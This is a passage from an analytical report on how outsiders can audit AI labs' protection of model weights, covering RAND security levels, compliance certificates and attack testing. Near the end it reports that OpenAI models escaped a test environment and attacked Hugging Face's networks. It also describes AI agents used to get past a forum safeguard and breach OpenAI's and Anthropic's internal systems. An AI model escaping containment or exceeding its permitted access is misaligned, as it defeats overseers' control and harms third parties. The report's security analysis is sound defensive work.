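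RAND warns that extra spending on defenses against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in defenses against another. Excellent software security, for example, does not protect against a bribed employee. An auditor therefore cannot award SL3 just because a developer has 38 of 40 measures in place, since the missing two might be the only protection against a particular route of attack. But RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belonged on each list than about which ones matter most, so an auditor who wanted to weight the measures would have little basis for doing so.

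An audit based on the levels could still be useful if it reported two conclusions separately. The auditor could list which measures the company met, which it replaced with something equivalent and which it lacked. A team that had tried to steal the weights could then give its opinion on which attackers would probably fail and why. A single grade combines these conclusions, and readers are likely to mistake a finding about paperwork and settings for a finding about which attackers the company could stop.

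### Rewriting SL5 as a set of controls

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has begun to turn the top level into more formal requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a preliminary draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1, in March. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, so it lists only what an AI company must add or change. The web edition, updated in June, contains 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk. NIST, the US standards agency that maintains the catalogue, is also developing overlays for AI.

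Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker much more concretely than RAND's definition of SL5 does. They assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. They also extend protection beyond weights to research, software, and model inputs and outputs.

In the draft's design, the developer's sensitive network has no connection to the outside world. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and run only code that has passed testing and been digitally signed. An enclave must fit within a single building, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should prevent theft even if the other defences fail. Anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted disks. These restrictions could make it impractical to train one model across several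 sites, which the draft lists as an open question.

Several of these requirements would be easy to audit. For example, links between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw or hidden backdoor in one does not expose the traffic. An auditor could inspect the devices, trace who made them and check that traffic stops if either is removed. RAND's benchmark, by comparison, limits hardware to equipment made in-house or by "an extremely reliable source", which leaves much more to the auditor's judgement.

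Meeting other requirements shows only that a company is trying. Training data from outside could contain hidden attacks, so the draft tells developers to isolate and screen it, and to invest in better ways of detecting such attacks. The draft acknowledges that today's detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. An auditor could confirm that the company had spent the money without learning whether its screening works.

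A company could also implement all 43 controls without reaching SL5. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, because the Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. SL5 also requires most of the controls in existing high-security standards, but the draft leaves the full mapping to later versions. No equivalent draft exists for SL4 or SL3, the latter being the level at the centre of the December 2026 dispute.

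For outsiders, the draft's biggest weakness may be that it lets developers approve their own buildings. It borrows from the rules for rooms in which US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence, but replaces the government as the accreditation authority with the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager. That is understandable in a standard for private companies, and a developer could still hire an outside auditor. But as written, a company could declare its own site compliant, and the public would again be relying on the company's word.

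The draft also acknowledges help from security staff at the companies it would apply to, including OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, though it says that being named does not imply endorsement. Their involvement makes the controls more likely to be practical, but an auditor using the standard should still check whether any requirement was weakened because a developer found it inconvenient.

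### A separate scale for research ideas

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale from model weights to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved about every eight months the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A rival that stole recent ideas could skip some of the work of developing them.

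Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors and define five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five categories of attacker. They rename RAND's original levels WSL1 to WSL5, with W for weights. "Level 3" alone is therefore ambiguous, because a company can aim for different levels on the two scales. For example, it might aim for WSL4 and ISL2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to want its weights than its insights.

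The new scale would be harder to audit than the old one. Weights are files, so an auditor can ask for an inventory of copies and look for unlisted ones. A research idea can be in a document, a chat message or the memory of a former employee, and someone can pass it on in conversation. The experts in the study rated risks from people, such as careless talk at conferences, as highly feasible for every category of attacker to exploit, including amateurs. An auditor could check the rules on who may learn what, but could not establish that nobody had disclosed an idea in conversation.

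The new report, like the 2024 report, is not an audit standard. It calls itself "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It helps a company work out what protecting a given idea from a given attacker would probably require, and leaves the company to decide whether the protection is worth the cost.

### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Faisal. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has examined how well the two developers protect themselves, went further on the record, saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against a state like China.

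"At or just below" can describe a company that has reached SL3, while "not even fully at" cannot. The difference is easy to lose in retelling. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) kept the paper's wording. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) used "at or below", and the summary above that article placed both companies below the "required" Level 3, although RAND's levels are not requirements.

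Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its internal systems is strongest against the finer distinctions in the rating. Distinguishing a company at SL3 from one just below it requires facts that outsiders rarely have, such as how many people can copy the weights, how often the company screens its staff, and whether the second layer of security holds when the first fails.

A reviewer without access can judge the broader part of the rating, that Anthropic is below SL4, much more reliably than the rest, because SL4 involves changes so large that they would be hard to hide. RAND suspected in 2024 that a developer could not isolate its weights as SL4 requires while using a cloud provider's standard service, and Anthropic sells its leading models through three commercial clouds. Anthropic's own exclusion of states with new zero-days also suggests that it is below SL4. Rosen asked whether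 a state could steal the weights, and for that question the gap between SL3 and SL4 matters far more than whether a company has fully reached SL3.

Public documents also partly support her narrower claim about SL3, at least for Anthropic. RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3 cover different attackers. SL3 includes insiders such as disgruntled employees, while ASL-3 excludes employees who can access the systems that process weights. Anthropic could therefore meet its own standard and still fall short of RAND's. This shows that Anthropic has not promised SL3, but it does not show that one of those employees would succeed in stealing the weights.

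The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges frontier companies more favourably than Rosen does, describing them as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. An outside reviewer would struggle to confirm that a company has reached that level. The reviewer can sometimes rule out a level by finding one required measure missing, but confirming it means checking all the required measures, most of which operate out of public view.

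Anthropic's reply, as Faisal reports it, does not include its own rating. Either company could answer the reviewers by stating which of the SL3 benchmark's measures it meets, without disclosing settings that a thief could use. The reviewers could also name the measures they believe are missing. Such lists would be more informative than the level, because a company that has no honeypots and a company where 300 people can copy the weights might both be "just below" SL3.

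## What do SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP show about weight security?

RAND's levels have no auditors of their own. For outside checks on their security, AI developers rely mainly on three older schemes that other companies also use: SOC 2, a report that accountants write; ISO 27001, an international certificate; and FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services. In all three, a qualified outsider examines a company's settings and records and questions its staff, which is a much more thorough check than reading its safety framework. But these schemes exist mainly to reassure customers about their own data, so they protect a developer's weights chiefly where the weights are on the machines that handle that data.

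### How accountants produce a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2. The company's managers first write a description of the system to be audited, covering what the service does and which software, people, procedures and data it depends on. The audit does not cover anything they leave out. They may also leave out controls that a supplier operates, such as the guards at a cloud provider's data centre, as long as they disclose the omission.

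The managers then choose criteria from AICPA's five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system does its job completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The criteria are broad. For example, one requires the company to restrict access to the information it is protecting, without specifying how.

The company picks its own controls to meet each criterion. One company might require a password and a second login factor, while another also requires a colleague's approval. Both can pass, so two companies with clean reports may have defences of very different strength.

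Finally, an independent accounting firm tests the controls and gives an opinion. If it finds serious failures, it gives a qualified or adverse opinion. A clean opinion means that the managers described the system fairly and that the controls give reasonable assurance that the company keeps its commitments. These commitments are mostly promises to customers. An AI developer will promise a bank that it will keep the bank's documents confidential, but it has little reason to promise the bank anything about the security of the developer's model weights.

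A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually between three months and a year, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions found. A Type 2 report is much better evidence that a control worked throughout the period, but it does not show whether the defences as a whole would stop a given attacker.

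Auditors usually test a frequent control by sampling. For example, a developer's SOC 2 audit might cover two-person approval for access to weights. If employees make 900 requests in a year and nine go through without a second approval, an auditor who checks 25 requests at random has about a 78 per cent chance of missing all nine. A theft that bypassed the request system would not be among the 900. The auditor could partly close this gap by starting from the storage system's log of who read the files and looking for the approval behind each entry.

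### What an ISO 27001 certificate covers

ISO 27001 starts from risks rather than promises to customers. The company chooses a scope, lists the risks to the information within it, decides what to do about each, and sets up regular internal audits and management reviews. Together these form the company's "information security management system". An annex to the 2022 edition lists 93 possible controls, and the company states which of them apply and justifies leaving out the rest in a "statement of applicability".

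A certification body checks the company's documents, then visits to see whether the company does what the documents describe. The certificate normally lasts three years, during which the body samples parts of the system in surveillance audits, usually once a year.

An ISO 27001 certificate is good evidence that a company manages its security in an orderly way, but weaker evidence about its protection against any particular threat. A developer could assess the risk that a foreign state steals its weights, decide that it cannot yet afford to prevent this, formally accept the risk and keep its certificate. This would be consistent with the standard, which exists to make companies take such decisions deliberately. An outsider would therefore learn more about the security of the weights from the developer's list of accepted risks than from its certificate.

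A newer standard, ISO 42001, applies the same approach to the management of AI. It adds requirements such as assessing how an AI system could affect people and assigning responsibility for the system throughout its life. It covers the responsible development and use of AI, and a company can meet it without testing whether an attacker could steal a model.

### Which certificates OpenAI and Anthropic hold

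OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in the December dispute over security levels, both hold SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP credentials. OpenAI gives the scope of its credentials in *Product compliance status* (2026), a chart it updated in July, and *Security & privacy*. Anthropic lists its own on a support page for business customers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Type 2, for the API (through which other companies' software uses the models) and the business versions of ChatGPT | Types 1 and 2, for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API |
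| ISO 27001 | The API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT for Education, among others | The same commercial products |
| ISO 42001 | Consumer and business AI "products and models" | The same commercial products |

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. The previous report covered the first half of 2025, so the two span 18 months without a gap. The latest audit used every SOC 2 category except processing integrity. Customers with an account on the portal can read the report, and anyone can see the ISO 27001 certificate.

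The badges on a developer's security page are not equally strong evidence. OpenAI displays five, for SOC 2, three ISO standards and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR programme, but the STAR badge is based on a self-assessment.

### Do these audits reach the research clusters?

OpenAI's chart lists only products. Neither it nor Anthropic's list mentions research clusters or unreleased models. This matters most for the strongest models. Astra was not on OpenAI's July chart, and OpenAI had still not released it in August, when it warned of the model's cyber capabilities.

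The auditors may have examined controls that protect the research systems, even if the list of products omits those systems. Products depend on the company's login system, code and hiring checks, which the auditors may have tested for the whole workforce. The full SOC 2 report should show whether the research systems were covered, because management's description has to define the audit's boundary. Either company could state publicly, in one sentence, whether that boundary includes the clusters that train unreleased models, and this would reveal very little of use to a thief.

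Anthropic's account of its weight security suggests that the certificates cover only part of it. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it had "attempted to broadly align" its programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, and had extended them to address risks specific to weights. A company can align itself with a standard without an audit. If auditors had tested the weight-security programme as a whole, Anthropic would have had good reason to mention it. Outsiders would most want the extensions checked, since the standards were not written with weights in mind.

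OpenAI's ISO 42001 certificate is the only one in the table whose scope includes "models" as well as products. Certificates can therefore cover more than products, but this one concerns AI management rather than resistance to theft.

### How FedRAMP checks a cloud service

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the most detailed of the three. With some exceptions, US agencies must apply it when they buy cloud services that store or process federal information. Its requirements come from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the draft SL5 standard also builds on. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* defines a control as a named safeguard or requirement that describes an outcome an organisation must implement, assess and maintain.

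FedRAMP selects a baseline, or minimum list of controls, according to how sensitive the government's data is. Rules in effect since July 2026 rename the Low, Moderate and High baselines Classes B, C and D, and add a lighter Class A. Class C has 322 controls and Class D has 409 (FedRAMP, 2026). Each had one more in 2023, according to FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation*, before FedRAMP dropped the control that required a plan for fixing known weaknesses. FedRAMP now asks for a list of accepted weaknesses instead because, as *What's Changing in 2026* explains, providers mostly used the plans to leave weaknesses unfixed for longer.

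On the traditional route, which FedRAMP calls Rev5, a provider documents how it meets each control and hires an independent assessor that FedRAMP recognises. The assessor must finish or update its work within the three months before the application. A sponsoring agency then reviews the evidence and signs a letter authorising the service to operate. After that, the provider must keep looking for weaknesses, report on them and undergo regular reassessment. FedRAMP now calls this ongoing certification, and used to call it continuous monitoring.

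FedRAMP is replacing Rev5 with a process called 20x. Under 20x, FedRAMP itself certifies the service, so the provider doesn't need an agency sponsor. *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together*, by the assessment firm Schellman, describes finding a sponsor as one of the biggest barriers to entering the market. 20x relies on software that repeatedly checks "Key Security Indicators", such as whether a provider restricts network traffic and logs changes. Class C requires at least two automated methods for each indicator and six months of results. Class D requires four methods and 18 months. A new service can apply before it has that much history if it has the mechanisms in place. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened the route to Classes A, B and C in August 2026, with a pilot for Class D still to come. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications in June 2027.

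The reform addresses old complaints about delay. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Cloud Security* (2024) that providers and agencies had trouble getting timely responses from others in the process. GAO had also found, in *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use FedRAMP to authorise cloud services. One of them was using 90 services that had not gone through FedRAMP. So an agency's use of an AI service does not by itself show that anyone has assessed the service to FedRAMP's standard.

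Each agency must still decide for itself whether to accept the risk of using a service that has a FedRAMP certificate. FedRAMP dropped the word "authorisation" partly because too many people inside and outside government thought it meant that the whole government had accepted that risk.

### Why the boundary follows the government's data

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) explicitly requires a provider to include in its assessment everything that is likely to handle federal customer data, or likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that data. The provider determines the assessment boundary itself and documents it for review. The stated aim is to keep the boundary narrow enough to exclude components that make no difference to the service's security.

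This rule brings some copies of the weights inside the FedRAMP boundary. When a model answers an official's question, the servers that run it, and the weights in their memory, handle federal data. Anthropic's *Claude for government* notes that when officials use its coding tool, their sign-in and the model's computation go through the FedRAMP High boundary. Controls on who can log in to those servers protect the weights along with the data.

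The rule gives an assessor no reason to look for theft of weights from a training cluster that never touches government data. Merely copying the weights does not affect the confidentiality, accuracy or availability of any federal record. One could argue that the cluster still belongs in scope because someone who tampered with a model during training could make it leak an agency's secrets later, but that argument applies only to tampering.

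A provider may include information about other systems in its FedRAMP application, but it must mark them as separate, and FedRAMP does not certify them. A developer could therefore give the government information about its training cluster, but would not get a certificate for it.

### Which AI services have FedRAMP approval

Several companies can hold approval for services that run the same model. The next table draws on OpenAI's April announcement of its approval (OpenAI, 2026), Anthropic's guide for public-sector customers, and FedScoop's coverage of Amazon's approval. It uses the older names for the levels because the companies still do.

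| Service | Level | Company whose service is approved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and the OpenAI API, in their FedRAMP versions | Moderate | OpenAI |
| Claude for Government | High | Anthropic |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock, in Amazon's government cloud | High | Amazon |
| Claude on Google's Vertex AI, with its Assured Workloads controls | High | Google |
| Meta's Llama on Amazon Bedrock, in Amazon's government cloud | High | Amazon |

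The last row shows that a FedRAMP level has little to do with keeping weights secret. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models for download, yet Amazon's High approval covers a service that runs them, because the level concerns the safety of an agency's own data, whoever else has the model.

Where Amazon or Google holds the FedRAMP approval, an assessor has examined the cloud provider's service. That is useful evidence about the copy of Claude on those servers, but not about Anthropic's offices or research clusters. Anthropic itself tells customers that FedRAMP certifies cloud services and that its models are software components that run inside them. It also says that Claude Enterprise, its main product for large businesses, does not have FedRAMP approval.

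OpenAI similarly keeps its government service separate. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes separate versions with fewer features, and agencies have to send API requests to a designated address. If OpenAI serves the same model to ordinary customers, it has copies of the weights both inside and outside the government service. Strong controls on the government copy then do little to keep the weights secret unless the other copies are equally well protected.

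A company can hold these approvals and still have a serious security failure, as OpenAI did in July 2026. According to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026), OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies on 10 July, a day after their public release, under its service's existing approval. That month, a group of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped a test environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, said on 23 July that he did not want companies that approached information security that way in the federal marketplace.

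But FedRAMP certifies a service, and its rule covers a test environment only if that environment is likely to handle or affect federal data. SOC 2 would not have helped either, because the period covered by OpenAI's latest report ended on 30 June. Even if the test environment had been inside the report's boundary, customers would have had to wait for the next report to read about anything that happened in July.

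### A theft that leaves both approvals intact

An imaginary lab has a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report for the year to 30 June and a service approved at FedRAMP High. In July it begins to train its next model on a new cluster that neither the report nor the approval covers. The five questions from the start of this subject have quite different answers for the systems covered by the SOC 2 report, the FedRAMP service and the new cluster.

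| | Customer product (SOC 2) | Government service (FedRAMP High) | Training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examined? | An accounting firm | An assessor that FedRAMP recognises | The lab's own staff |
| With what access? | Records, settings and interviews | Much the same, plus penetration tests | Full access, but no outsider had it |
| Over which systems? | Those in the managers' description | Those likely to handle or affect federal data | The whole cluster |
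| Against which attacker? | None in particular | None in particular | Whichever the lab chose |
| How long ago? | The year to 30 June | The past year, with further checks since | Whenever staff last looked |

In October an intruder copies a nearly finished version of the model from the cluster. The SOC 2 opinion remains correct because it covers other machines and an earlier period, and the FedRAMP approval remains correct because the cluster held no federal data. In January the lab releases the model and loads it onto the approved government service. An assessor may rightly find that service's protection of the weights excellent, even though the intruder has had a copy for three months.

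The lab can truthfully tell customers that its new model runs in a FedRAMP High environment. That statement is about the service, and a reader would be wrong to assume it covers every copy of the model.

The certificates might still give an outsider some evidence about the cluster's security. If the lab's researchers use the same laptops, login system and hiring checks as the staff who run the product, the auditors have tested some of the defences the intruder had to get past. The strength of this evidence depends on which controls apply to the whole company and which apply only to the product, which the lab could disclose. If the research network is separate and has its own administrators, almost none of the audited controls would apply to it.

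### What the certificates do well

SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP were built for another purpose, but they are still relevant to weight security. All three push companies to close easy routes to theft, such as stolen passwords, which would let a thief take weights without a zero-day exploit. FedRAMP's Class D baseline requires multi-factor login, event logs and penetration tests by independent testers. These requirements partly overlap with RAND's SL1 and SL2 benchmarks.

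FedRAMP also overlaps with what developers say they do specifically to protect weights. Of the ten controls that Anthropic named in February, nine have at least a rough counterpart among the 409 that FedRAMP requires at Class D. These include a rule that only approved software may run, the identification of devices, and a control called "prevent exfiltration", which also requires the provider to test periodically whether data can get out. Class C does not include the exfiltration control. The tenth control, two-person approval, appears in NIST's catalogue as "dual authorisation", but FedRAMP does not require it at any level. A service can therefore pass at the highest level even if one employee, acting alone, can get access to the weights.

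The other strength is evidence over time. FedRAMP 20x requires at least two automated methods per indicator, so one check may keep working when a fault disables the other. This is a sensible defence against failures like the one in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, which also disabled the filters' log. It works only if the two methods do not depend on the same log, which an assessor would need to confirm.

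SOC 2 also allows a developer to widen the boundary by adding its research clusters to the managers' description, along with controls such as two-person approval and a stated limit on outgoing data. The auditor would then test those controls for a year and report the exceptions. But a developer has reasons not to do this. Research systems change constantly, a wider boundary brings more work and probably more exceptions, and customers who want a clean report about their own data gain little from it.

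Standard-setters could make an extension easier by agreeing on a list of controls. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays that would adapt SP 800-53 to AI, including one for developers of AI systems. An auditor could use such an overlay to examine several developers against the same list, instead of against the controls each had chosen. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, outlines an extension of FedRAMP that would authorise AI developers themselves for federal business.

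FedRAMP's experience suggests some caution about writing numbers into such a list. It used to set many values itself, such as requiring providers to do a task at least every 30 days. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) reports that almost no provider tried to exceed these values on paper. Even a company that did the task daily would commit only to doing it every 30 days. FedRAMP has now removed most of the values and expects providers to state what they actually do.

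The same could happen with weights. If a standard allowed 20 people to copy them, a developer that needed only eight might promise 20. Letting each developer state its own figure avoids this, but then the certificate is less informative unless outsiders can see the figure. A useful extension of SOC 2 or FedRAMP to weights would require the developer to disclose how many people can copy them, and the auditor to confirm that this number was accurate throughout the year.

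## What do penetration tests, red-team exercises and bug bounties prove?

Auditors for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 mostly check whether a company's controls exist and work. In an attack test, someone tries to break in, and the result is closer to what outsiders want to know about model weights. If the attempt succeeds, a clean certificate offers little reassurance. How much a failed attempt shows depends on how serious it was, and companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to judge that.

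### How the three kinds of test differ

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a security flaw. For a penetration test or red-team exercise, a company contracts with a team it chooses. The table shows how companies usually run each.

| | Penetration test | Red-team exercise | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find as many flaws as possible in named systems | Reach one objective, such as a copy of the weights | Find any flaw the company will pay for |
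| Permitted routes | The listed systems, often without tricking staff or entering buildings | Any agreed route, which can include staff, suppliers and premises | The listed products, usually without tricking staff or touching other companies' systems |
| Duration | One to a few weeks | Several weeks to several months | Open-ended |
| What the defenders know | Usually the dates and the testers | Usually nothing, apart from a few managers | That strangers may be testing at any time |
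| What the testers report | A list of flaws ranked by severity | The path they took, how far they got and when the defenders noticed | One flaw at a time, and nothing about failed attempts |

These are conventions, and companies use the names loosely. A company could call a week-long scan of its website a red-team exercise, so the entries in the table matter more than the name.

Testers' goals affect what they find. Suppose a lab has a contractor account that nobody closed, a shared folder with a password in it, and a backup server that accepts the password. Penetration testers might list these as three minor flaws, or see only one if their contract covers only the backup server. A red team looking for weights would try to use all three in sequence.

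A red-team exercise also tests the people who monitor the network. An unannounced exercise is one of the few ways to estimate how likely a developer is to notice a theft. In a penetration test, the defenders often know the dates, so a quick response is weak evidence that they would respond as quickly on an ordinary weekend.

Bug bounties are good at finding flaws that a company's own staff have overlooked, because many people with different skills can look. But a lack of reports is very weak evidence of security, because nobody outside the company knows how many bounty hunters looked and gave up, or whether any looked at all. A three-week testing contract at least establishes that somebody spent three weeks trying.

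### What a failed attack is worth

A thief needs only one working route to the weights, so a break-in by testers is stronger evidence of weak security than a failed attempt is of good security. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show roughly how large this difference is.

Suppose an outsider starts with a belief *p* that a lab meets its stated security standard. Let *a* be the chance that testers find no route to the weights if the lab does meet the standard, and *b* the same chance if it does not. After a clean result, the outsider's belief should be

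*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

A lab could announce "no route found" after a test by competent or weak testers, but the result is stronger evidence of security if the testers were competent. For example, an evaluator might start out 50 per cent confident that a lab is secure and put the chance of testers finding no route into a secure lab at 90 per cent. That chance is below 100 per cent because a standard that promises to stop "most" attackers allows some attacks to succeed. If competent testers would find no route into an insecure lab 40 per cent of the time, a clean result raises the evaluator's confidence to 0.45 / 0.65, or about 69 per cent. If weak testers would miss an insecure lab's flaws 80 per cent of the time, the same result raises it only to 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53 per cent.

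If the competent testers find a route, the outsider's belief falls to 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14 per cent. This is a drop of 36 percentage points, compared with a rise of 19 if they find none. For a claim with no exceptions, such as "no single employee can copy the weights", *a* is 100 per cent and one success reduces the belief to zero.

Repeating the test helps if the attempts are independent. A second clean result from equally competent testers would raise the belief from 69 to about 84 per cent. Nearly seven clean results from the weak testers would be needed to match one from the competent team. But a team that returns every year with the same methods will probably miss what it missed before, so its second clean result adds much less than the formula gives.

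The formula also holds only if the outsider hears about every test. A lab could instead commission three tests and publish only a clean one. An insecure lab would get at least one clean result from three competent teams about 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³), and a secure lab almost always would. The published result then raises the outsider's belief that the lab is secure to only about 56 per cent, even though the testers were good and their report was honest.

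All these percentages are invented, and *b* is hard to know. One way to estimate it is to plant flaws without telling the testers. If they find six out of ten, a lab with a single flaw of that kind would get a clean result roughly 40 per cent of the time. Ten is a small sample, and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, but even a rough estimate would be more useful to a reader than the testing firm's reputation.

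### How three researchers reached OpenAI's internal code

In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron went from OpenAI's public help forum to its internal code in under 72 hours. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July. Employees can connect these accounts to other services, and the researchers used one such connection to reach OpenAI's private code repositories. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), they proposed a harmless code change as proof and stopped there, without examining the source code. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its side about 14 hours after the first report and later paid the team $6,500.

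In CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, the researchers describe gaining access to employees' accounts and code, not to model weights, though the headline could suggest that they had broken into the model itself. The code was still valuable. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, relays the Wall Street Journal's sources as saying that the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". The case therefore bears more directly on RAND's newer scale for research insights than on its scale for weights.

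Nobody has shown whether a thief could have continued from the code to the weights. A proposed change normally takes effect only after someone approves it, and the researchers did not test whether a malicious one would be approved. They were right to stop there because they had no permission to go further. A red team assigned to reach the weights would have had that permission, and could have reported whether reviewers, network separation or limits on outgoing data stopped it.

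OpenAI's reply showed that a bounty's scope limits what researchers can demonstrate. The team reported its findings through the bounty programme, but OpenAI said that the programme explicitly excluded the forum, which runs on another company's software. OpenAI said it paid for the flaw in its own systems and not for the actions against the forum. A researcher who kept strictly to the rules would have left the forum alone and so could not have demonstrated this route into the internal code, but a thief would have had no reason to follow those rules.

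The case also shows how quickly an accurate finding that a safeguard held can go out of date. Deutscher reports that the researchers' first attempt, with one of Anthropic's Claude models, failed against a safeguard on the forum. Anthropic released a stronger model the next day, and that model found a way past the safeguard.

The top reward in OpenAI's bug bounty programme was $20,000 when it began, according to ITPro's *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards*. OpenAI raised it to $100,000 in March 2025. The company announced another increase in November 2026, according to *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* (Hale, 2026). Larger rewards should attract more skilled people, but they are still small next to the value of a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A bounty therefore mostly shows what honest researchers can find, and does little to persuade someone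 who already plans to sell access to report the flaw instead.

### How AI agents reached Anthropic's business systems

Anthropic had a similar experience in October 2026. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, set AI agents to look for ways into the company. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software in less than 12 hours. They found paths into sales, human resources and IT systems, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). *EEUU* (Crónica Viva, 2026), which draws on the Washington Post, lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages among the material they reached.

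Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had seen a limited set of internal information. It said that the intrusion did not compromise model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude, and that it had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and, Abdullahi reports, of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty. Cathedral says it followed the standards of security research.

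Some coverage focused on who had carried out the break-in, such as Tangermann (2026), *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, whose headline mentions the connection to Musk. His company xAI competes with Anthropic. A tester's motives are a good reason to doubt exaggerated claims about the consequences, but they hardly matter to whether the break-in happened, because Anthropic confirmed it. Motives matter more when a test finds nothing. If a friendly firm says it tried hard and found nothing, nobody else can confirm the effort from the outcome.

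Outsiders have only Anthropic's word about the weights. Its statement is plausible, since a company has no need to keep model weights on the systems that hold its sales records and job offers, and separation between parts of the network is one of the ten controls Anthropic listed in February. But the break-in tested that separation only if the intruder tried to get from the sales software into other parts of the network. It shows that a capable attacker could get useful information from the edge of the network. Salaries and private messages could help someone choose an employee to bribe or impersonate, and Anthropic says it defends against attempts to reach the weights through insiders.

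According to Crónica Viva, Anthropic's monitoring detected "part" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. The monitoring therefore missed some of what the agents did, and how well it worked depends on what it missed. If it missed the first entry but raised an alarm an hour later, it did fairly well. If the agents had already copied the salary records and messages by then, it was too late to protect that data, though it might still have been in time to protect a multi-terabyte file elsewhere.

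Both teams entered through software from other companies. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, told the Washington Post that connecting outside applications to corporate systems was already an enormous problem for everyone. These two cases show that a test that excludes suppliers' software leaves out a route attackers would use. They are not enough to estimate a failure rate, partly because successful break-ins get far more attention than failed ones.

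### What developers publish about tests of their own systems

Developers publish very little about the attack tests they commission on their own infrastructure. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that SpecterOps, a US security firm, would simulate attacks across its corporate, cloud and production environments. This is more than many companies disclose, but the announcement did not include an objective, a duration or any results. Under Anthropic's 2025 standard, the findings of such tests were to go to management.

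The disclosure about the METR researcher's attacks on Anthropic's internal monitoring comes closer to being useful, because the public knows who ran the test, how long it lasted and its broad results. But the researcher was not trying to copy the weights.

Developers write far more about attacks on how their models behave than about attacks on the servers that hold the weights. They often call the behavioral work "red-teaming" too, but it usually means trying to get a model to give dangerous advice or ignore its instructions. OpenAI's public Security Bug Bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities, while its separate public Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of serious misuse and safety risks that don't qualify as vulnerabilities. A model could refuse every harmful request in a behavioral test while its weights sat on a badly protected server. When a company reports months of external red-teaming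 before a release, a reader concerned about weight theft should first check whether the work included attacks on the servers.

### How financial regulators test banks

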